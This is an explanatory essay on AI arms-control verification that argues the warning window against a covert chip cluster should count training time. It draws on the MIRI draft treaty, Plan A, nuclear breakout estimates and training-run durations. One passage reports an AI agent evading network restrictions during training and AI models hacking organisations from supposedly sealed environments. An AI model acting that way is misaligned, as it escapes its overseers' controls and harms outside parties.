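# How training time affects the warning before a covert AI cluster produces a dangerous model

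## Chip limits, hidden clusters and the stages of training a model

Some researchers want states to restrict the most capable AI systems by treaty, as earlier treaties restricted nuclear weapons. Their proposals rely largely on controlling AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train large models. States would declare their chips, open them to inspection and cap the computation used for any one model. A party could cheat by secretly training a forbidden model on chips it had not declared, and the other parties would have limited time to find out and respond. This warning window runs from when the party starts assembling a covert cluster (a set of chips networked to work on one job) to when a dangerous model is ready. A dangerous model here means one with the capabilities the agreement exists to prevent, though people dispute where that threshold lies.

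The warning period continues after the cluster is working, because the project still has to train its model. Training frontier models, the most capable of their day, has taken months.

### Why an agreement would limit chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms can easily be copied onto a drive, but computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, based a draft treaty on this difference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that frontier training needs thousands of these chips and that the supply chain is very narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them,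 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce such chips. However, China has an emerging domestic supply chain.

Scher and colleagues would rather cap what a model can do than how much computation goes into it. They cap computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and inspectors can define and measure computation. The cap is therefore only as good as the link between computation and capability.

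A covert project under such a regime would begin by gathering undeclared chips. It could leave chips out of its declaration, buy them from smugglers or divert them from new production. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have likely already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China. The project would then have to assemble its chips into a cluster, which takes a building, cooling, fast links between the machines and a lot of electricity. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The project would then train the model before it could use it. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips because it requires heavy computation.

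A developer planning a covert cluster can gather chips for years before the warning window opens, and might have all of them in storage by the day it starts building the cluster.

### What happens in a training run

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far off the model's predictions were, adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. In a large run, thousands of chips share this work and constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter a lot.

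In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of data, much of it text. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions or complete long tasks. Post-training then continues from the same weights with more targeted material. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

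During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, so that they can resume if hardware fails partway through. A checkpoint is a file, so anyone with a copy can continue training from it on other chips and for other purposes.

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second, usually measured against the H100. The MIRI draft defines one H100-equivalent, or H100e, as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, so a cluster of newer chips may count as many more H100e than it has chips. No run reaches the full speed of its hardware, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run uses.

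With those quantities, the length of a run is a division:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

where $C$ is the total FLOP, $N$ the number of H100e, $p$ the peak speed of one H100 and $u$ the utilisation. Take a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100e at 40% utilisation. The cluster performs $10^5 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, and the run lasts about 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days. Call this the reference run. Doubling the chips would halve the figure on paper, and so would an algorithm that needed half the operations. How far either holds in practice is a harder matter.

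### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which the draft calls the Strict Threshold. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and data and could ask for checkpoints. Smaller runs would have no oversight. For models that already exist, any further training would have a lower limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP. Developers have openly released the weights of many such models, and a treaty can't recall those copies, so the lower limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

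These limits are low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold by the middle of that year. They say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they describe their numbers as guesses. They set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave room for better algorithms. By the drafters' expectations, a covert project would therefore break the agreement long before it had a dangerous model. The reference cluster passes $10^{24}$ FLOP about seven hours into its 146 days of training. The draft does not require parties to wait for training to finish, and it tells them to assume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence.

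The draft enforces the limits on training by controlling clusters. Any set of chips above 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller sets may stay where they are, provided nobody pools them. Building the reference cluster entirely from these smaller sets would take 6,250 of them.

An appendix sets deadlines for finding the clusters, largest first, and lists how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit number format, which doubles an H100's peak speed, and 50% utilisation, so each chip works two and a half times as fast as in the reference run. The last column below gives the times under the reference run's assumptions.

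| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline for registering it | Days to $10^{24}$ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues assume | Days to $10^{24}$ FLOP, 16-bit at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 | 29 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 | 293 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 | 1,829 |

From 10,000 H100e downwards, each deadline falls at or just before the time when the smallest cluster it covers could finish a forbidden run. This looks deliberate, which would mean the schedule already takes training time into account. But larger clusters in each band could finish well before the deadline. The day-10 deadline covers clusters from 1,000 to 10,000 H100e, and a cluster of 9,000 would need only 1.3 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. The same cluster would need about 650 days for a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the deadline would then leave plenty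 of time, provided the search succeeds. Whether the deadlines are strict enough therefore depends on how much computation a dangerous model takes.

The draft is not fully consistent about deadlines. Its fifth article gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness. Their agreement leaves chips in place for permitted uses, so a state that chose to violate it might move quickly. They call the time it would need its breakout time, a term also used in nuclear arms control. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter breakout time to keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

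### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published another proposal, called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The group recommends the plan but says it does not expect events to go this way.

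The plan's first steps resemble MIRI's. According to *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. Inspectors would probably enforce the stop by checking that chips only run existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors, describes how the plan handles chips in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and the power demand of large sites, and move them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side's auditors can inspect. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for these sites is still one to two years away.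 Companies then train new models inside the whitesites under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, and spend the following years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The number missed would grow with a country's total stock, so a country that owned 6.7 million H100e could keep back 100,000, enough for the reference cluster.

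The two proposals differ on how long the restraint should last. MIRI's team wants the option of a halt lasting decades. It would also ban research into better algorithms, because such research would steadily shrink the cluster a cheat needs. Alexander treats the hidden 1.5% as a reason not to wait that long. The group calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and the deal should have served its purpose before then. Both plans depend on an estimate of how fast a hidden project can move, so an error in that estimate would damage either one.

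The obvious worry about both is that they are politically unrealistic. Semafor's *View*, a sympathetic column on Plan A, likened the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put politics and greed aside.

### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement of either kind is in force. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, but the United States imposed them unilaterally to preserve its lead, and they don't limit what a chip's owner can train with it.

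At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts and explains that the names differ because Trump dislikes the term AI and says "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole. The name therefore does not mean that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in MIRI's sense, an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

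US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader commitment to guardrails on AI safety, but this claim needs a stronger source.

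On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Disputes over chip exports continued around the summit. Trump and Xi were expected to meet next at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

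Scher and colleagues sketch a path by which states might reach the agreement they propose, which gives a rough sense of how far away that agreement is. States first make joint declarations on responsible use. They then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. The two powers negotiate a training cap and the consolidation of chips only in a third stage. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions belong to the first two stages, but the reported terms don't include the second stage's advance notice of training runs.

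## Why the count should run to a trained model

The harm from a covert cluster comes from a dangerous model, so the other parties can still prevent it until the cluster has produced such a model or started running one that already exists. The simplest estimate of the warning window ends too early, because it counts only how long a cheat would need to get the cluster running.

### Adding up the stages

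The full window is the sum of four stages:

$$W = t_{\text{assemble}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{prepare}}$$

Assembly ends once the chips are installed and connected. During testing, engineers look for faulty chips and cables and make short trial runs. Training lasts from the start of the main run until the model has the dangerous capabilities, including any post-training this requires. Preparation is everything between the end of training and the first harmful use, such as checking what the model can do, copying it to the machines that will run it and connecting it to the tools it will use.

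The other parties don't get the whole of $W$, because they need time to notice. If they detect the project $D$ days after assembly began, the warning they have left is

$$R = W - D$$

If $D$ is larger than $W$, they have found out too late.

This rough example assumes that assembly takes 120 days. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives around four months as the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre, though a builder who has to hide may well be slower. If training takes 146 days, as in the reference run, and we strictly allow no time for testing or preparation, the window is 266 days. If another party finds the cluster on day 150, the model is still 116 days away, but someone counting only to a working cluster would conclude that the warning ran out 30 days earlier.

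Finke counts only the time until the data centre is built, but he is asking how much notice a state should have to give before it withdraws from an agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and is starting to build, and he recommends four months' notice because construction could take that long. This may well be right for his question. Signatories that already own clusters could start training on the same day as the outsider, so training time delays both sides and cancels out. But a party that wants to prevent the outsider's model, and not just match it, can also use the training time to act.

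The sum follows from the definitions, and it is hard to find anyone who argues for it outright. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest. Its economic model of a pause between two rival countries counts the time until a secret project reaches the leader's frozen level of capability, so the count continues after the hardware is ready. However, capability in the model rises continuously with research, and the model doesn't separate building a cluster from training on it.

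Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want detection to come before a state has gained "any meaningful unauthorized advantage" in developing advanced AI. This also suggests that the count should continue after the cluster is built, although a large idle cluster could be considered a kind of advantage. They list unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations, but do not work out the time between them.

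*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking training runs through records kept by the chips, ties its deadline to training. Its inspectors aim to catch a forbidden run within a set number of days after it ends, 30 in a worked example. A scheme that met this target could still find the run a month after the model was finished. Detection then might help others punish the violator or limit the model's use, but it would not reliably stop anyone from making the model.

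### Breakout time in nuclear arms control

Nuclear negotiators have faced a similar choice about where to stop counting. In their field, breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) for one weapon. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon.

By American estimates, Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce one weapon's worth of material, fell by a factor of about fifty while its time to a weapon hardly changed. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), these limits meant that Iran would need at least a year to produce the material. American intelligence agencies thought the remaining steps towards a weapon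 would also take about a year and that Iran could do them at the same time, so a weapon was about a year away. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. By March 2022 American officials estimated that Iran could make the material in as little as a week, but the next month a State Department official still put the other steps at about a year.

That second estimate is less certain. In 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke of "several months" without explaining his assumptions, and the Congressional Research Service calls the current public timeline unclear.

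According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), people often confuse the time a state needs to produce the material for a bomb with the time it needs to build the bomb. This makes a threat look more immediate than it is. It can also create the impression that others must act before the state has its material, which may then be used to justify a military strike. The article cites leaked Israeli estimates from June 2020 of six months to the material and about two years to a bomb.

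The closest AI counterpart of a hall of centrifuges is a cluster, and the counterpart of enrichment is training. Nuclear breakout time starts with the centrifuges largely in place and runs until they have made the material for a weapon. A count that stops at a working cluster leaves out the production run, so it is narrower than even the narrow nuclear measure.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a finer measure. In its safeguards glossary, a "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which nobody can rule out someone making a bomb, for example 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. "Conversion time" is the time needed to turn a material into the metal parts of a weapon, and it depends on the starting material:

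| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium or thorium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume a well-prepared cheat. All the necessary plants exist, the workers have practised on substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are finished and tested. The estimates leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant, assemble the bomb and carry out any later steps.

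Conversion time determines how quickly inspectors should notice a theft. An older edition of the IAEA glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between the diversion of material and its discovery. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes a passage from the glossary stating that detection time should roughly equal conversion time, although inspectors may take longer in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. The agency's timeliness goals build on this, so inspectors need to check a store of highly enriched metal much more often than a store of reactor fuel.

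An AI agreement could use the same method. Inspectors would assume that a cheat had its data, code and staff ready, and their yardstick would be the shortest time a cluster of a given size would need to train a dangerous model. MIRI's deadlines for registering clusters look like a version of this, based on the time needed to do a fixed amount of computation rather than to train a dangerous model.

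Copying the IAEA's rule exactly would leave too little time to respond, though. If detection takes as long as conversion, inspectors raise the alarm about when the weapon parts are finished, and the only time left to respond is however long the steps outside the estimate take. On the reference cluster, a party that needed 60 days to respond would have to detect the run within 86 days of its start, not 146.

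The arithmetic also can't determine how much warning is enough. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under Obama, wrote that the one-year goal for Iran was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". According to an article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963 to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

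### Where the parallel fails

Each bomb needs its own supply of material. The Arms Control Association thinks it highly improbable that Iran would break out for a single untested weapon, so a realistic attempt would take longer than the usual estimate for one bomb. An AI agreement has no such margin, because a second copy of a model requires only copying the file and having the chips to run it.

States that develop nuclear weapons have typically tested them with large explosions, which other countries would very likely detect, but an AI developer can test a model inside its own building.

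Other differences from the nuclear case give outsiders more time or make the project easier to detect. Iran could have designed a bomb while its centrifuges were running, so two one-year jobs would have taken only one year. A covert AI project can write its code and collect its data early, but it can't train a large model before it has the chips. The nuclear steps after enrichment take several months or longer and are easier to hide than enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Training is no easier to hide than assembling the cluster. The reference cluster draws at least 70 megawatts throughout the run, and Wasil and colleagues list heat and power use among the signs that other states could look for. The project can't move the trained model elsewhere on a drive until training ends.

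The largest difference between nuclear and AI agreements may be in what the parties want. Some nuclear agreements rest partly on each side's acceptance that the other can destroy it. The article in War on the Rocks points out that a race for AI might give the winner a lasting monopoly, in which case a state that expected to win would have little reason to accept monitoring. The nuclear record is therefore more useful for measuring a warning window than for predicting whether rivals will agree to one.

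### When the stages overlap

The four-stage sum assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends, but a project in a hurry would overlap them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, believes that developers can, with engineering effort, add new chips mid-run. A covert project could begin training on its first few thousand chips while still installing the rest.

Suppose it installs 100,000 H100e at a steady rate over 120 days and puts each chip to work immediately, with no losses. On average half the chips are running during that time, so the project gets through as much training as the full cluster would in 60 days. It then needs another 86 days, and the window is 206 days instead of 266. As long as assembly takes no more than twice the training time, the formula for this case, again ignoring testing and preparation, is

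$$W = t_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t_{\text{assemble}}$$

The real saving would probably be smaller, because enlarging a cluster during a run takes work and may interrupt the run. Overlap also can't shorten the window to less than 146 days, the training time with all 100,000 H100e running, so it can only reduce the time that assembly adds.

A government could skip assembly by using clusters it already had. Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for leaving what he calls "dry tinder". *Additional research for Plan A* describes his worry that the plan allows a great deal of computing power to build up for permitted uses, which the owners could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. A count that ended at a working cluster would then give no warning, because the cluster would already be working. The whole window would consist of training and preparation. Inspectors at a declared site might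 at least notice the change quickly.

### Models that become dangerous before training ends

A model can become dangerous before its training run ends. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent in it got past network restrictions. Preparing a trained model for use may also add little time. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how several of Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three organisations from environments that were supposed to be sealed off. The damage seems to have been limited, but it happened without anyone deploying the models against those organisations.

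These cases are a good reason to end the count when the model first becomes dangerous, rather than at the scheduled finish. The training term then covers only the operations needed to reach that point. If the reference model became dangerous 60% of the way through its run, the term would be 88 days. The count could stop at the cluster only if the model were dangerous almost as soon as training began, when its weights are still close to random numbers. An agent practising tasks has normally been through pretraining already, so OpenAI's incident probably happened a long way into the model's development.

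Nuclear analysts have had a similar disagreement. In June 2022, Albright and Burkhard argued in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* that Iran had no breakout time left, because it already had enough uranium enriched to 60% to be sure of making a nuclear explosive. The American estimate three months earlier was about a week, but it measured the time to weapons-grade uranium (around 90%), and this difference in endpoint accounts for much of the gap.

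For AI the endpoint matters far more, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes. On the reference cluster the possible training times range from hours to months:

| Computation at which the model becomes dangerous | Training time on 100,000 H100e at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 7 hours |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2.9 days |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 29 days |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 146 days |

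If $10^{25}$ FLOP were enough, leaving out the training time would change the estimate by only three days, which would hardly matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities may need less computation over time, which would let more parties violate an agreement. A cautious planner would therefore use the shortest training time that seems plausible, much as the IAEA assumes that a cheat has practised.

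### When a party already has a dangerous model

A party that already holds a dangerous model needs only chips to run it. It spends no time on training, so the warning window covers only assembly, testing and any remaining preparation. In this case, ending the count at a working cluster is almost right. The cluster could also be much smaller than the one that trained the model, because running a single copy usually takes far fewer chips than training it.

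The count should still end at a dangerous model ready for use, but whether training time adds to the warning depends on which models exist when the agreement starts. Training time would add to the warning for any dangerous model if none existed yet, but otherwise only for models more dangerous than the existing ones. Plan A may have this problem, because it lets companies reach roughly the level of the best human experts before they stop. Anyone who stole or kept a copy of such a model could use it without any training, and whether that defeated the agreement would depend on what the model could do.

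A model just short of dangerous is an intermediate case, because a cheat could train it further. It is like Iran's earlier stock of uranium enriched to 20%. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to that level takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

Inspectors therefore have to look for models being run at large scale, as well as for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers both and defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Running a stolen model on fewer chips, or for less time, would fall outside that definition.

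### Why not just count to the cluster?

A cluster is much easier to define than a dangerous model. Inspectors can count its chips, measure its power supply and photograph it from above. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors verified that a training run had stayed under its limit, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the original worry. Koopmanschap and Barten start from capacity for a similar reason. They want every stock of chips large enough to violate the agreement to be controlled, whatever its owner does with it.

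This is a strong argument for writing the rules about clusters, but it doesn't follow that the warning ends when the cluster works. The Iran deal limited centrifuges and uranium stocks, which inspectors could count, and negotiators chose those limits to achieve a certain breakout time. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time had been "a useful metric" for setting the technical terms. An AI agreement could similarly make a hidden cluster a violation, so that the parties could respond as soon as someone found it, and still estimate their remaining time up to the point when the model would be trained.

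A short count is sometimes the safe choice because it makes governments act early, but the Iranian case shows that it can also do harm. A government that believes its warning has run out may use force when it still has time for inspections or sanctions, or give up on stopping a project that is still months from finishing. A short count could also persuade governments that no agreement gives enough warning to be worth signing.

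A more serious difficulty is that inspectors who discover a working cluster may not know when training began. If they found the reference cluster running, with no other information, the model might be 146 days away or already finished. Records kept by the chips could narrow this range, but a covert project has a strong reason to use chips that keep none. The inspectors would then have to date the start of the run from power use, deliveries or informants, and until they did, they could not safely assume that any training time was left.

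## How long frontier training runs last

The reference run's 146 days were calculated by division, and no developer has reported a run of exactly that kind. The lengths of real runs would be the obvious check, but developers publish few of them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pretraining, includes an indicator for the duration of the final run. A developer should give both the calendar time and the chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) and make clear what the duration refers to. Such figures are hard to find for any of the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026. Most of the known lengths are for models with released weights.

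### Runs with a known length

Two models from 2024 give a baseline. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 H100s, or 78 days if every chip ran throughout. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites a training cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

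Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has an unusually detailed timetable. The Chinese company Meituan reports in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that it pretrained its model within 30 days. The American start-up Arcee AI trained the base version of Trinity Large in 33 days, according to the company's account in The Decoder. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) confirms the size of the cluster. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the lengths of training stages for a much smaller model.

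Developers often leave out the total FLOP, but it can be estimated with a common rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, where a token is a word or part of one. LongCat-Flash and Trinity Large use only some of their weights for each token, so the estimate counts only those weights. For example, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* reports 17 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 13 billion weights per token, so the estimate is $6 \times 1.3 \times 10^{10} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

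| Model and year | Length | Chips | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | About 78 days | Up to 16,384 H100 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | About 57 days | 2,048 H800 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, 2025 | 47 days of pretraining, 9 of post-training | 512, then 1,024 H100 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ (estimate) |
| LongCat-Flash, 2025 | Up to 30 days of pretraining | "Tens of thousands" of accelerators | $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ (estimate) |
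| Trinity Large, 2026 | 33 days for the base model | 2,048 B300 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ (estimate) |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | About 23 days of pretraining, 7 of mid-training | Up to 512 | $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

All but the last of these runs exceeded $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and none took longer than three months. Arcee's run cost about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital the company had raised. A start-up can therefore afford a run that the draft would forbid. The reference run is about 13 times the size of Llama 3.1's.

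Llama 3.1 needed about 35 times as much computation as Olmo 3 but took less than twice as long to train, because Meta used 16 times as many chips. The training times in the table reflect how many chips each developer was willing to commit more than how much computation each model needed.

Chip counts can also mislead. About 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the computation for LongCat-Flash in 30 days. If Meituan used 20,000 accelerators, each averaged only about 6% of an H100's peak speed, so they were either much weaker chips or badly underused. The run also started from a half-size model that Meituan had already trained, and the 30 days may not include that training.

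Technical problems also lengthen a run. Ettinger and colleagues measured a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip at 41% utilisation. At that speed, the main pretraining phase of 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 32,500 chip-days, but crashes and other engineering trouble raised that by 25%, to about 40,700. If the reference run's 40% utilisation covers only the time when the cluster is running, losses of this size would lengthen the run from 146 days to 183. Meituan's cluster was available 98.48% of the time, which would add only two days. A covert project might well lose more time than either, since it can't easily get help from the manufacturer when something breaks.

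### Pretraining and post-training

Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining consisted of 9.5 days on 512 H100s, 35 days on 1,024, and 2.5 days for two shorter stages, one on selected high-quality data and one on long documents. Post-training then took nine days. The team spent about two days training the model on worked examples, running four versions in parallel to find the best settings. Tuning it on pairs of better and worse answers took about 18 hours of computing but was spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, of which the team lost at least one.

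After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension used about 113,000 chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts pretraining for the same model at about 1.05 million chip-hours, so the extension added 11% to the chip-hours but 45% to the days.

EngGPT2 is a similar example on a smaller scale. Its mid-training stage used about 5% of the chip-hours but lasted seven days because it ran on only 64 chips. Utilisation stayed well below 10% in post-training.

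The warning window depends on calendar time, and post-training's share of computation is a poor guide to its share of that time. If the reference run's 146 days covered pretraining alone, Olmo's proportions would add 28 days of post-training, or 93 with the longer reinforcement learning run. Those proportions may not apply to a frontier developer, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated several stages to find good settings and used a fraction of their chips for the longest one. It is also unclear when post-training ends. Arcee AI, for example, released Trinity-Large-Preview while it was still training the model with reinforcement learning.

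### The trend since 2020

None of the 2025 and 2026 models in the table was among the largest of its time. Epoch AI has the best data on the largest models. In 2025 it analyzed 38 language models published after 2020 that had estimated training times and were among the five largest by training computation when they came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training time grew by about 1.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

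This interval reflects the scatter among the 38 models. It doesn't account for the models that were excluded because nobody could estimate how long their training runs lasted. If those models differ systematically from the 38, the true trend could lie outside the interval.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. Their current share looks smaller. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in frontier training computation at 5x a year. Longer runs contribute 1.4x a year, which is about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 3.6x a year has to come from more chips, faster chips and better use of them.

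### Why longer runs stop paying

The trend can't continue for long if developers want value for money, because a developer that starts later gets better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline $T$. On some day $S$ it buys all its chips, fixes its algorithms and starts training, and it stops at $T$. The later it starts, the more each dollar buys. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, the computation it gets by the deadline, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, is

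$$F(S) = F_0\, e^{gS}\,(T-S)$$

where $F_0$ is a constant. The first factor rises as the developer waits and the second one shrinks. To find the best starting day, take the derivative:

$$F'(S) = F_0\, e^{gS}\,\bigl[g\,(T-S) - 1\bigr]$$

While $T-S$ is greater than $1/g$, the derivative is positive and the developer gains by starting later. Once $T-S$ is less than $1/g$, the better technology no longer makes up for the training time lost by waiting. The best length is therefore $1/g$, regardless of the budget or the deadline.

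For its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve by 3x a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves by 1.35x. As continuous rates these are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\ln 1.35 \approx 0.30$, so

$$\frac{1}{g} = \frac{1}{1.10 + 0.30} \approx 0.71 \text{ years} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

The 2022 version gave nearly 15 months, mainly because it assumed algorithmic progress of 1.7x a year. That rate came from research on image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that it was their largest uncertainty and probably too low. The result is still sensitive to this rate. Epoch AI gives a range of 2x to 6x a year. With hardware progress held at 1.35x, the best length is about 12 months at 2x and just under 6 months at 6x. Epoch AI's full interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

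Growing budgets can shorten the best run further. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that spending on training was growing about 2.8x a year. A developer that has to buy everything on the first day would then also wait for more money before starting, which shortens their estimate of the best run to 6.5 months. Epoch AI left this effect out in 2025, arguing that developers can add chips during a run and so needn't wait.

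That is right if only hardware and budgets improve, but less so if algorithms improve too. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps adding chips but must keep its original algorithms. At the 2022 growth rates, the limit is then 10.2 months, well below 15. Starting with a better algorithm would also make better use of every chip added later, so the developer gains more by waiting for one. With Epoch AI's newer rates for algorithms and hardware, and budgets still growing 2.8x a year, the same equation gives about 6.6 months, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 8.6.

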